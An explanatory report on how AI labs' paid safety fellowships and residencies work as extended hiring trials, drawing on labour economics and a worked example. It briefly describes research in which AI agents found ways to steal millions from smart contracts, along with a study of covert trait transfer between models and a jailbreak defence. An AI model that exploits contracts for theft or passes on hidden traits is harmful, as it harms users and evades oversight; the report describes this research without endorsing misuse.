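# Paid fellowships and internships as extended work trials for AI lab safety hiring

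## What is an extended work trial, and which lab programs resemble one?

An extended work trial is a paid period of weeks or months of real work, after which an employer may offer the person a permanent job. Law firms have long used summer positions this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run paid, time-limited research roles that can serve the same purpose in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies call the people in these roles fellows, residents or student researchers, and this report calls them all participants. A participant normally works under a mentor, a researcher at the lab who supervises the project and is usually the lab's main source of evidence about the participant.

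All three labs build large general-purpose AI models and pay people to study how such models could go wrong. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude models. In an autumn 2026 recruitment notice, Anthropic said its safety teams include Alignment Science, led by Ethan Perez; Alignment Training, led by Sara Price; and Alignment Stress-Testing, led by Evan Hubinger. (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.) OpenAI, also in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to work on safety, its priority areas included evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini models. Its safety teams are part of a very large research organization, and its *Student Researcher Program* has one application for all of Google's AI teams.

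### How a trial differs from other ways of assessing or training people

In an extended work trial, the participant does work the employer wants done, for long enough that a project can go wrong and the participant can try to fix it. A work test is a task lasting hours or days that the employer sets during the application as a sample of the work. An interview is less like the job, since it lasts about an hour and the interviewer has little to go on beyond the candidate's answers.

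The labs still interview and test people before admitting them to these programs. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement for its Fellows Program lists a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. OpenAI's *Residency 2026*, the most recent advertisement for its six-month Residency, describes multiple technical assessments over several weeks. Jackie Hehir, who manages the Residency, told prospective applicants in an online information session (OpenAI, 2025) that the technical bar for residents is on a par with the bar for permanent staff. The tests differ because residents need strong mathematics and coding but not deep knowledge of machine learning. Participants have therefore passed a fairly conventional selection process before a mentor starts watching them, so any success rate for the trial partly reflects that earlier selection.

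Probation is easier to confuse with a trial, since both involve watching someone do the job. But a new employee on probation keeps the job unless someone objects, while a trial participant's contract ends on a known date and they leave unless the lab acts to keep them. OpenAI's Residency resembles probation in that residents are salaried employees with health insurance and a retirement plan from the first day. However, they need a new offer to stay, and Hehir was clear that not all of them get one.

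A training course is designed to teach participants a curriculum. One example is ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers who want to move into alignment work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes it as four to five weeks of in-person teaching, with all its course material free online. It does not end with an employer's hiring decision. Independent research fellowships, such as MATS (12 weeks, in Berkeley or London) and Astra (five months, in Berkeley), can feel much like a lab's own fellowship to participants, and MATS mentors often come from the major labs. However, the organizations that run these fellowships have no lab jobs to offer, so a lab that wants to hire a MATS participant has to start its own hiring process.

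### What a program needs in order to work as a trial

The tasks in an extended work trial have to be real, because six months on an exercise nobody needs would show the lab only how a participant handles exercises. Hehir said that after a first project done closely with a mentor, residents get work at the top of their team's list. Hart Andrin, a former hedge-fund researcher who went through the Residency and stayed, recalled that people outside his team assumed he was permanent staff. According to Anthropic's current program page, mentors there pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them. These are real research projects that often end in a published paper, but unlike staff, fellows mostly use external infrastructure (open models, public interfaces and rented computing) rather than the lab's internal code and models.

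Someone who sees the work must also have a say in hiring, or at least be able to influence whoever does. Even a glowing report from a university supervisor is only a reference from someone the company doesn't know. All the programs below avoid this problem by pairing participants with a mentor or host team at the company, although how much of the work a mentor sees varies a good deal.

The period needs a fixed end date, which forces a decision, and the possibility of a job offer. The programs differ most on the offer, as the labs' descriptions of suitable applicants show. Anthropic looks for fellows who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and OpenAI tells applicants that residents should be open to consideration for full-time roles afterwards. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026), however, is for students who will not be seeking full-time employment after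 the role, since the program is "non-conversion eligible". Recruiters use "conversion" to mean turning an intern into a permanent employee.

### Four programs compared

The Anthropic fellows' stipend comes to a little over $65,000 across four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported an annualized salary of $210,000 for OpenAI residents, or around $105,000 for the six months. A job-board copy of OpenAI's 2026 advertisement shows $220,000. Google publishes one US pay range for doctoral students and a lower one for bachelor's and master's students, which appears in *Student Researcher, BS/MS, Winter/Summer 2026*.

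| Program | Length | Pay | Employment status | Access to internal systems | What the lab says about a job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months full-time, with possible extension | $3,850 a week in the US, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Employee of an outside firm, under the 2025 terms | Limited: fellows primarily use external infrastructure | Anthropic guarantees no offers, but strong performance may indicate a good fit |
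| OpenAI Residency | 6 months full-time | $210,000 a year (2025 figure), plus relocation help | OpenAI employee | Works inside a research team | OpenAI may consider some residents, depending on performance and business needs |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Monthly stipend (no figure in the announcement), plus computing support | External researcher | None; fellows get credits for OpenAI's public interface | OpenAI makes no mention of one in its announcement |
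| Google Student Researcher Program | 12 to 24 weeks, at least four days a week | $118,000 to $157,000 a year for PhD students; $92,000 to $122,000 for others | Google intern | Works with a host team; the advertisements do not specify access | Google rules out conversion to a permanent job |

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. Anthropic's 2026 advertisement for fellows lists a stipend and benefits but doesn't name an employer, so the "outside firm" entry comes from the August 2025 version, in which Anthropic told applicants that a third-party talent partner would employ them. Under this arrangement, called an employer of record, one company handles the contract, payroll and benefits while another directs the work. Anthropic still uses it for a newer fellowship, so it probably applies to the main program as well.

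Google's terms also vary from page to page. Google DeepMind's page for the 2025–2026 cycle lists the 12-to-24-week length, the four-day minimum and a requirement to work in person at a Google office. In Google's job advertisements for 2026, the length, time commitment and location are flexible, depending on the project and the host. A student at Google DeepMind could reasonably expect the stricter terms, but would need to ask to be sure.

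OpenAI does not publish what residents can access, but there is decent indirect evidence that they work on the same systems as everyone else. Andrin's main advice to new residents was to get unstuck quickly when colleagues merge changes to the software and something breaks, which is a problem only for people who share that software.

Of the four programs, the Residency comes closest to the definition of an extended work trial. Residents are employees who work on a team's own research for a fixed term, and OpenAI considers them for permanent jobs. The Anthropic Fellows Program also leads to job offers, but the lab observes fellows less directly. Many fellows work from shared spaces in Berkeley or London that mentors visit. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley space, also manages the applications and interviews.

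As described, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is much like Anthropic's program. It lasts just under five months, offers desks at the same Berkeley workspace, assigns mentors from the lab and expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. However, OpenAI does not state any link between the fellowship and a job. It could still hire a fellow who impressed a mentor, based on months of evidence, but applicants have no grounds for counting on that.

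Google's program, by contrast, hires students onto the company's own research teams but offers no direct route to a permanent post. The host team still learns what a student is like to work with, and can use that knowledge if the student applies for a job after graduating. The program therefore works as a hiring trial only for students who choose to return, with a long delay before any hiring decision.

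Two of the four programs also cover much more than safety. Hehir said OpenAI's residents join teams anywhere in the research organization, from image and video generation to the models behind ChatGPT, and that safety is one of several interests she tries to match. Google's advertisements cover research teams across the company. A safety team can directly assess a resident or student only when that person works with the team. Anthropic's fellowship began as a safety program and has since expanded beyond it. A notice for the January 2027 intake from USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, lists tracks in reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good outputs) and in machine learning systems and performance, alongside the safety and security tracks.

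### What the labs say the programs are for

These programs can serve as work trials, but the labs don't always give that as their reason for running them. OpenAI comes closest with its Residency, which it describes as a way to identify, mentor and develop people with unusual potential, with the stated goal of building "a talent discovery engine". The Safety Fellowship's stated purpose is to support independent research and develop the next generation of safety researchers. Google presents its student roles as academic collaboration on research that matches company priorities.

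Anthropic appears to use its fellowship to produce research, train newcomers and screen potential hires. When it announced the program, it said it wanted to speed up safety research and widen the pool of people able to do it. It pointed to about a dozen projects that its staff had completed with outside collaborators in the previous year, many of them published at leading venues. It did not mention hiring as a reason. There is good evidence that the research aim is sincere. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and the program has produced Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models, among other things. Anthropic also reports helping many fellows into safety jobs at other organizations, which suggests that recruitment isn't its only aim. In later advertisements, however, it asks for people who want to work at Anthropic and says that a strong performance may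 count in their favor.

### How the programs developed

OpenAI was first, with Scholars and Fellows programs running by 2018. By Hehir's account, the Fellows program took people from neighboring scientific fields and the Scholars program took people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees. OpenAI had made more than 20 full-time hires through its mentorship programs in three years when it merged the two into the Residency in 2022, with a first cohort that April. The merger also moved participants from a curriculum to active projects alongside OpenAI's teams, which made the program much more like a work trial. Anthropic announced a pilot in late 2024 for 10 to 15 fellows, who would spend six months on safety research from March 2025 without being Anthropic employees. By September 2025 it was advertising about two months, with four more available "based on progress and performance", and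 by the spring of 2026 the program was a single stretch of four months. The weekly stipend rose from $2,100 to $3,850 over roughly the same period, and more than 200 fellows have now taken part. OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship, also as a pilot, on April 6, 2026.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic added two roles that give participants more access to its own tools. The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Residents work with frontier models for between six weeks and six months and are paid the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellow role is for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. According to its advertisement, fellows will use internal evaluation tools, though their contracts are with an employer of record. Residency applications closed on November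 22 and the fellows start on January 12, 2027, so neither role has a hiring record yet.

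## Why would a lab pay for months of observation before hiring?

An application gives a lab little direct evidence of how good a safety researcher's future work will be. Most papers have several authors, and a hiring team can't easily tell which of them had the idea. Grades and coding tests measure skills that a researcher needs, but someone can do well at both and still choose poor questions. When Anthropic opened its Residency, it said that as AI models become more capable, a researcher's value lies increasingly in setting a direction and choosing worthwhile problems. An hour's interview is a weak test of that judgment, because it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

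Research results are also slow and noisy. A project can fail because the researcher was careless or because the idea was wrong, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Anthropic's fellows get four months, a computing budget and a project idea from an experienced mentor, and up to a third of them still have no publication from the fellowship. Some of those have presumably only just finished, and others will have picked an unlucky topic. A lab therefore can't reliably tell strong researchers from weak ones by their publications alone. A mentor also sees how the person reacts when the first experiment doesn't work. But four months is normally enough for only one project, so even a mentor who meets a fellow every week sees them work on a single topic, which may have been a lucky or unlucky choice.

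The main harm from hiring the wrong person is the time senior researchers spend supervising them. Senior researchers are scarce and have their own work to do. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as a single team on a few large research efforts, so a weak colleague would probably slow down other people's work too. A fellow's contract also expires, so the lab doesn't have to decide to dismiss a weak fellow as it would a weak employee.

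### Learning by doing the job

In 1979 the economist Boyan Jovanovic published a theory of why people change jobs. In it, nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job, but this becomes clearer the longer the worker stays. Productivity depends on the match between worker and employer, so the same person may do badly at one firm and well at another. A job lasts only if the match turns out to be good. Giuseppe Moscarini, another economist, calls this the benchmark model of worker turnover in labor economics.

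If Jovanovic is right, better interviews can help only so much, because a lab can't learn some of what it wants to know until the person does the work. A trial lets the lab learn this before making a permanent offer. It also follows that a lab can turn down a participant without concluding that they are a bad researcher. Someone who struggles under a mentor who wants fast experiments on large models might do very well in a more theoretical group.

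The closest evidence on how employers use trials for skilled staff comes from business schools. Kuhnen and Oyer (2016), in *Exploration for Human Capital*, followed 1,482 students at a leading American business school who applied to 383 firms between 2007 and 2009. They treated a candidate's productivity as the sum of three parts:

productivity = general ability + fit with the industry + fit with the firm

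Employers can already learn a good deal about a student's general ability from grades, so the researchers expected a summer internship to be most informative about fit. They could measure how uncertain an employer was about industry fit by checking whether the student had worked in that industry before.

Firms preferred applicants who had worked in their own narrow industry, but less strongly when hiring interns. These applicants had 1.66 times the odds of other applicants of getting an internship offer, and 2.38 times the odds of getting a full-time offer. Firms were more willing to take a chance on inexperienced applicants when they could easily let them go. At the end of the summer, about 63% of interns with experience in the industry received a full-time offer, compared with 40% of the rest.

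Kuhnen and Oyer think the firms were learning who fitted the industry, which seems the most natural reading. They acknowledge that experienced interns may instead have been more productive because they already knew the business. The study is good evidence that employers value what they learn in a trial, but because its data end at the job offer, it doesn't show whether they ended up with better staff.

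Anthropic's fellows are often in the position of the less experienced interns. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. A physicist's record may be excellent evidence of general ability, but a lab can only guess from it how the physicist will take to safety research.

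### Why uncertainty can be worth paying for

Edward Lazear argued in *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998) that firms can have good reason to prefer candidates they are unsure about, because a firm can keep the ones who turn out well and dismiss the others.

Suppose a lab can hire either of two people at the same salary. One will certainly produce 100 units of work a year. The other is equally likely to produce 60 or 140, an average of 100. If the lab had to keep whomever it chose, it would have no reason to prefer either. But suppose it can replace the second person after a year with someone who reliably produces 100. Half the time it keeps a researcher who produces 140, and half the time it switches to one who produces 100, so from the second year on it can expect an average of 120. Economists call the extra 20 a year option value, after financial options, which give their owner the right to buy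 something later without the obligation. The gain grows with the number of years the good researcher stays, so young people are particularly attractive risks.

But if every lab can see that the researcher is worth 140, and they would be worth 140 anywhere, rivals will bid their pay up to 140 and the first lab will gain nothing from the discovery it paid for. Lazear therefore required that the first employer have some advantage over other firms, such as private information about the worker or a cost to the worker of changing jobs. He also required that part of the uncertainty be specific to the firm. If the researcher would be worth only 115 elsewhere, the first lab can outbid its rivals and still come out up to 25 ahead.

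Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, tested these ideas on American baseball players from 1987 to 1993. Baseball suits the theory unusually well because teams watch their players in the minor leagues, performance statistics are plentiful, and a player in his first years in the major league can't negotiate with other teams. As Lazear had predicted, players with more variable performance earned a premium. The paper also cited major-league teams' spending on the minor leagues as a sign of how much employers will pay to weed out the worst risks early.

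A lab fellowship somewhat resembles a minor-league team, except that fellows can leave whenever they like. Bollinger and Hotchkiss noted that if teams had to compete for a player every year, what they had learned about him would become public and his wage would reflect it. The baseball results therefore support Lazear in a market where employers had a much stronger hold on their workers than any AI lab has.

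A lab that runs a trial learns more about the candidate than its rivals do, though they can see some of the same evidence. Anthropic asks its fellows for public output, usually a paper, which rival labs can read, and skill at machine learning is valuable to all of them. But a paper shows little about how much help the fellow needed or how they took criticism, and the mentor knows both. Anthropic also has questions specific to it, such as whether the fellow works well with its teams and wants to work on its research agenda. Its advantage is probably greatest in the last weeks of the fellowship, before the paper has circulated. OpenAI should have a larger advantage with its residents, since they work inside its teams and outsiders see less of what they do.

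Lazear also expected competition among employers to pass some of the option value on to risky workers as higher starting pay. That doesn't seem to happen much in these programs. Anthropic advertises one stipend per country for all its fellows. Kuhnen and Oyer found similarly fixed pay in the business-school market they studied, where employers posted a salary for each position before seeing candidates. With a fixed rate, an employer can take a chance on someone unusual without paying extra.

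### Why train people who can leave?

Fellows learn a lot at the lab's expense, and they can take what they learn to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms would not pay for such general training because another employer could poach the worker afterwards, but some firms do. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, Autor (2000) studied agencies that supply office workers to other companies. In a 1994 government survey of 1,002 agency offices, 78% offered free training in skills such as word processing. Workers did not have to take a job through the agency afterwards, and almost half the training took place before a worker's first assignment.

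Autor argued that agencies used the training to find out which workers were good. An agency first offers training together with slightly lower starting pay. People who learn quickly accept because they expect the training to lead to better jobs, while people who doubt their ability have less to gain and go elsewhere. The agency then watches the trainees learn. For a while it knows more about them than other employers do, so it can recover the cost of the course by paying them a little less than their work is worth. Autor noted that an agency could test people without training them, but a test wouldn't normally reveal their motivation or how fast they learn.

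The wage data fitted this account. In the published version of the paper, Autor (2001) reported that agencies offering training attracted higher-ability workers but paid them less after the training. In the earlier version, he also found that agencies facing more competition were more likely to offer free training. If AI labs behave the same way, competition for researchers should lead them to offer newcomers more mentoring, even though it also makes poaching more likely.

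The comparison has limits, most obviously price. The agencies' trade association estimated that training cost about $150 per person in 1997. An Anthropic fellowship costs hundreds of times as much, so what the lab learns about each fellow has to be worth far more.

### Who chooses to apply

A trial affects who applies as well as what the lab learns about them. Joining a four-month program with no promised offer is a risk for someone with a secure job. The risk makes more sense if they think they have a 70% chance of staying on than if they think they have a 10% chance. The decision to apply therefore gives the lab some information before it has assessed anyone.

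This sorting is probably weaker at the labs than at Autor's agencies, where lower starting pay helped deter people who doubted themselves. Anthropic's weekly stipend comes to about $200,000 a year, a large raise for most doctoral students, and a fellowship looks good on a CV whether or not a job follows. Even a student who thinks Anthropic will never hire them therefore has good reasons to apply. The risk that no job follows is more likely to deter an established engineer with a well-paid permanent job, who may be just the kind of applicant the lab wants.

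Self-selection also depends on how people judge their own ability, so a trial can attract overconfident applicants and put off strong candidates who underrate themselves. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it tells applicants in its 2026 advertisement not to rule themselves out too early and mentions imposter syndrome, the feeling of being less competent than others think.

Participants get to judge the employer too. Jovanovic's theory is about the match between worker and employer, and a researcher has as much reason as the lab to want a good one. After four months, a fellow knows whether their mentor gives useful advice and has at least some idea of whether they agree with the lab's approach to safety. Some will decide not to stay, and the lab loses much less if they leave then than if they leave a year into a permanent job.

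### A worked example

The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show what a trial can add to interviews.

Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom one in five would do well as permanent researchers. Call these 200 people strong and the other 800 weak. Interviews pass 70% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that someone who passed is strong:

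(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.14 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 47%

So a lab that hired everyone who passed would hire slightly more weak applicants than strong ones, because weak applicants are far more numerous and even a small share of them is a lot of people. Now suppose everyone who passes goes through a trial, and mentors approve 85% of the strong participants and 15% of the weak ones.

| Stage | Strong people remaining | Weak people remaining | Share who are strong |
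|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After interviews | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| After the trial | 119 | 24 | 83% |

The trial cuts the number of false positives, weak people whom the lab hires, from 160 to 24. It also adds 21 false negatives, strong people whom the lab misses, to the 60 already turned away at interview, so the lab hires 119 of the 200 strong applicants. Most of the strong people it misses are turned away before any mentor has seen them work. A lab worried about missing good people would therefore do better to let more applicants into the trial than to make the trial more lenient, although it would have to pay for more places.

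A trial is worth most when strong candidates are fairly rare. If half of all applicants were strong, 78% of those selected by interviews alone would be strong, and the trial would raise this to 95%. That is a much smaller improvement for the same cost per participant.

The lab could also add a second round of interviews, which would cost very little. If the second round were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 98 strong people and 32 weak ones. That group would be 75% strong, not far below the trial's 83%, but the lab would lose more strong people than it would with the trial. The two rounds would probably make some of the same mistakes, however, because a weak candidate who talks well about research is likely to impress both interviewers.

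A trial can suffer from the same problem. The 83% figure assumes that a weak person who got through the interviews is no more likely than any other weak person to win over a mentor. But mentors like articulate people too. Suppose mentors approve 40% of the weak people who passed the interviews, instead of 15%. Then 64 weak people get through, and the share of strong people falls to 65%. In the worst case the two stages overlap completely. If every applicant took the trial, mentors would approve 170 of the strong people and 120 of the weak ones. With complete overlap, those groups include all 140 strong people who passed the interviews and 120 of the 160 weak ones. The lab would hire a group that was only 54% strong, hardly better than the 47% it had before the trial began. The value of the trial therefore depends on whether mentors notice things that interviewers miss, and an accurate trial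 that repeats the interview is mostly a waste of money. (How accurate real selection methods are is a separate, empirical question.)

The trial itself also takes supervision. In the example, mentors spend four months on each of the 160 weak participants, or about 53 person-years in total, and the lab avoids hiring 136 of them. This reduces the time spent supervising weak researchers only if those 136 would have stayed in permanent jobs for more than about five months, and it saves a great deal if they would have stayed for two years.

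### What a trial costs

Anthropic's published terms allow a rough estimate of the cost. A stipend of $3,850 a week for four months (just over 17 weeks) comes to about $67,000. Computing at about $15,000 a month adds $60,000, for a total of roughly $127,000 per fellow. At the 35% minimum joining rate Anthropic reports, the lab spends about $360,000 on fellows for each one who eventually joins.

The figure leaves out some costs. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, a notice for graduate students, lists benefits and other research expenses on top of the stipend and computing. Anthropic must also pay for workspaces and for running the application process. Mentor time is harder to price. Half a day of mentoring a week for each fellow would add about $17,000 per fellow, or $48,000 per hire, if the mentor's time is worth $500,000 a year, the top of the range that Anthropic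 offers its senior residents. The cost could be higher, because a mentor's own research may be worth more to the lab than their salary.

In other ways the estimate is too high. Fellows outside the United States get less (£2,310 a week in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada), and not every fellow will use the whole computing budget. More importantly, the money also pays for research. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. It would presumably have paid for that work even with no interest in hiring the fellow. If the research is worth half of what the fellowships cost, the net cost of screening falls to about $180,000 per hire, and if it is worth the full amount, that cost falls to zero.

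The price of the trials might be reasonable even if the research were worth nothing. In the worked example, the lab puts 300 people through a trial, which would cost about $38 million at $127,000 each. It avoids 136 bad hires, at a cost of about $280,000 for each one avoided, and loses 21 good ones. Judging by what the lab pays senior residents, a bad hire who stayed for a year could easily cost $280,000 in salary alone. The lab's Conceptual Reasoning Fellows earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, so for many of them, pay alone will be about as much as a research fellow's stipend and computing together.

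Lazarus reported in July 2025 that Meta's packages for elite AI researchers could exceed $300 million over four years. At that rate, $360,000 would cover less than two days. These offers were so high in large part because the recipients' ability was already well known, and few fellows would have been candidates for one. Lazarus cited an estimate that only about 2,000 people in the world could advance the most capable AI models, and described OpenAI's Residency as a way to get talented people at a bargain price by looking outside that group. The lab pays these people less because it takes on the risk that some of them won't work out.

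## What can Anthropic learn about a fellow in four months?

Anthropic has usually tested fellows for three and a half to nine hours before the fellowship begins, and applicants who do badly don't get the longer trial.

### Getting in

Anthropic described the entry process most fully in an August 2025 advertisement. Applicants supplied references who could say what they were like to work with. They then took a 90-minute Python coding test while Anthropic collected written feedback from the references. The next stage was a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. In the final round, applicants discussed research ideas with an Alignment Science team lead for 15 minutes and spent five hours on a take-home project, followed by a half-hour review. Anthropic also phoned their references at this stage.

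The process changed within weeks. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), a page of anonymous reviews, one London applicant described a September 2025 email from Anthropic about the new final rounds. They consisted of two 55-minute coding sessions, one of them on working with language models, and the 15-minute research discussion. Anthropic had dropped the take-home project, the only task long enough to resemble research. This cut the total testing time from just over eight hours to just over three and a half. A job-board copy on The Rundown AI still lists a take-home for Anthropic's separate fellowship for scientists.

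The coding test has four levels, and applicants must pass every check at one level before they can see the next. Each level adds requirements, so they have to keep reworking their earlier code. Anthropic told applicants that most automated tests are pretty bad but that this one is unusually good, and for some teams as informative as an interview. The test may be less reliable than Anthropic suggested. In *I failed my Anthropic interview*, the pseudonymous blogger Fail. Learn. Repeat. (2025) describes finishing with two minutes to spare, then retaking the test later that year and finishing in about 35 minutes. Practice probably explains some of the difference, but a lab that saw only the first attempt would have had a poor idea of how fast this person could code.

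The research discussion is the part of the process closest to the job, but it is the shortest. The blogger got stuck on the first of two open-ended questions, sat in silence for about three minutes, and had plenty of ideas only after a walk. About an hour after the call, the blogger's references heard that Anthropic no longer needed to speak to them, and the recruiter canceled the remaining interviews the next day. In Exponent's *Anthropic Machine Learning Engineer Interview Guide*, another applicant described brainstorming with a potential mentor who gave almost no feedback, which made it hard to know whether to continue with an idea or try another.

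Most of these accounts come from people Anthropic rejected, and a handful of anonymous reviews can't show how accurate the tests are. Still, a 15-minute brainstorm favors people who think of ideas quickly, while a researcher with four months and a mentor can work more slowly. Someone like the blogger might therefore do well in the fellowship but have little chance of getting into it.

References have the opposite problem. They draw on months or years of work but often come from people Anthropic doesn't know, and one professor's "excellent" may be another's "fairly good". A lab would much rather have a calibrated reference, meaning one from someone whose standards it knows and can compare across candidates. Anthropic has nevertheless given outside references a good deal of weight. In March 2026 an applicant reported on Glassdoor that Anthropic contacted references first and sent the coding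 test only once it was satisfied with them. In a more recent advertisement for economics and policy fellows, Anthropic says only that it may ask for references later in the process. By the end of a fellowship, it has the opinion of a mentor who works there, which is better than an outside reference.

### Mentors, projects and Constellation

Anthropic narrows down what fellows might work on before they arrive. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said the program's lead would collect project proposals from its researchers, get feedback on them and coordinate the choice of the best. The lead would also match fellows to projects and mentors based on the fellows' skills and interests. Fellows still choose among the projects that mentors pitch.

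A fellow usually starts with a problem that an experienced researcher thought of and others have approved. This is a sensible way to produce good research in four months, but it limits what Anthropic learns. As Anthropic said when it opened its Residency, much of a researcher's value now lies in choosing worthwhile problems. The mentor can see whether the fellow improves the idea or notices when it is no longer worth pursuing, but gets less evidence about whether the fellow could have come up with a good idea alone.

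Fellows often work together. In each of the three example projects that Anthropic listed in an advertisement for its 2026 cohorts, at least two researchers worked under two or more mentors. In one, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian worked with Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng on AI agents that found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Having a second mentor makes the assessment less dependent on one person's taste, but sharing a project with another fellow makes it harder, even for a mentor, to tell who did what. Some mentors come from outside Anthropic, such as Owain Evans, who helped supervise one of the three projects. They can recommend a fellow but presumably can't decide whether to hire one.

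A mentor spends much less than four months watching a fellow. For the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack. If the current program does the same and each meeting lasts an hour, mentor and fellow meet for about 17 hours over the fellowship, while the fellow works for nearly 700. Those 17 hours are nearly five times as long as the shorter version of the entry tests. Mentors also learn about fellows from their messages, results and drafts, but they don't see most of a fellow's working day.

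Constellation, the Berkeley non-profit that runs the safety fellows' application process and workspace, also observes them. It aims to place people in useful jobs across AI safety. According to its job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager*, these managers combine project management with coaching and performance management for the researchers Constellation hosts, including Anthropic's fellows. In a few cases, they have worked on the research closely enough that they might merit authorship. A manager may therefore know things the mentor doesn't, such as how much prompting a fellow needed to meet a deadline.

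Neither organization has said whether these managers influence Anthropic's job offers. Their aims differ slightly from Anthropic's, because part of their job is to help fellows find suitable work anywhere in the field. Constellation also supports OpenAI's fellowship, so people at OpenAI might well hear about a strong Anthropic fellow through the same staff.

### What a checkpoint adds

Between the six-month pilot and today's four-month fellowship, Anthropic ran a version in which it judged each fellow after about two months and could add four more, depending on how well the collaboration was going. The program lead's job included designing the performance criteria for these extensions. Anthropic hasn't published those criteria.

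An early checkpoint lets a lab spend more of its time on the people it is most likely to hire. Under this design, which Anthropic was advertising in August 2025, the average length of a fellowship depended on how many fellows got an extension:

average length = 2 months + (share extended × 4 months)

If Anthropic extended the more promising half of its fellowships to six months and ended the rest at two, the average would still be four months, the length of the current program. The total stipend, computing and mentoring would therefore stay the same. Six months is enough time to finish a paper and start something else, so a lucky first topic would matter less. Mentors would also have to judge each fellow at two months, and they could later compare that judgment with how the fellow turned out. The two-month decision would give fellows a clear sign of whether a job was likely.

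The drawback of a two-month checkpoint is that two months is a short time in research. A careful fellow with a difficult problem may have nothing to show by then, while someone with an easier problem already has a result. Fellows who know about the checkpoint therefore have a reason to choose the easier problem, and the mentor learns less about their judgement. A checkpoint also makes the fellowship riskier for anyone who would have to leave a permanent job. In August 2025 Anthropic ideally wanted fellows who could stay for six months, but promised them only about two.

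Anthropic hasn't explained why it dropped the two-month stage. A fixed four months is probably easier to organize, particularly now that the program has multiple cohorts a year and each needs its own round of matching. The current program allows extensions, which may still work as a checkpoint, but they come much later, and Anthropic might grant one just so a fellow can finish a paper.

Four months is often too short to finish a paper. In its early 2026 advertisements, Anthropic said more than 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. By the summer, in an advertisement for reinforcement learning fellows, it attributed that figure to just one earlier cohort. The figure is higher than the publication rate for all fellows, though some papers may have been produced but not published. Some early fellows also had up to six months, which must have helped.

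Anthropic may have to decide whether to hire a fellow whose paper is still a draft, before anyone outside the project has reviewed it or anyone knows whether other researchers will find it useful. The mentor's view of how the fellow worked therefore matters more than any publications that eventually come out of the fellowship.

### What mentors can see

Mentors get their best evidence on whether a fellow can turn an idea into a working experiment. They see this every week, including when something goes wrong. They can also see how fellows work with AI tools, which the entry tests don't cover, assuming fellows are allowed to use them as other researchers do. The applicant on Exponent had to complete an exercise about language models without using one, and took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to see unaided thinking even for jobs that would obviously involve AI.

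Fellows show their judgement in what they choose to do next. In a study of what they called subliminal learning, fellows had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect survived strict filtering of the data and appeared only when both models came from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers didn't simply contain a hidden reference to owls. During a project like this, a mentor can see whether the fellow thinks of such checks or waits for someone to suggest them, which is hard to tell from the finished paper.

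A mentor can judge communication from meetings, messages and drafts. Anthropic says it greatly values communication because its research is collaborative, and in its 2026 advertisements it looks for people who can "implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". In the 2025 version, it put more emphasis on independence and asked for people who could carry out a project on their own while taking feedback on its direction. Weekly meetings are a fair test of independence because the fellow has to make most of the small decisions between them. But a fellow who seems very independent to the mentor may be getting a lot of help from a Constellation manager or a project partner.

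### What mentors can't see

Most fellows do their research outside Anthropic's systems, although the current terms allow exceptions that the pilot did not. A fellow normally writes code for one project, and perhaps one other person has to work with it. Staff have to understand a large codebase that other people wrote and keep changing. Some people who are quick and inventive on a small project find working in a large codebase frustrating or are bad at it, and a mentor may be unable to tell in advance.

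Fellows also generally can't study safety questions about models that Anthropic hasn't released, so their mentors can't see how well they would do so. The fellowship doesn't test discretion much either when the goal is a public paper. Fellows also rarely have to work within the constraints of a commercial product. A method for blocking dangerous requests may work well in a paper but be too slow or expensive to run for every Claude user, or may refuse too many harmless questions. One fellow's method did become part of Anthropic's safeguards, but most fellows won't have to take their research that far.

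These gaps seem fairly small for jobs in Alignment Science. In the 2025 advertisement for a program lead, Anthropic said that collaborations through the fellowship and similar programs had recently produced most of its research papers, probably meaning those of the Alignment Science team, which was advertising the job. If so, the fellows' work was close to much of the team's own, even without internal access. The fellowship is a weaker test for a job building training systems, where most of the difficulty comes from the internal code and the scale of the computing.

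### From safety to reinforcement learning

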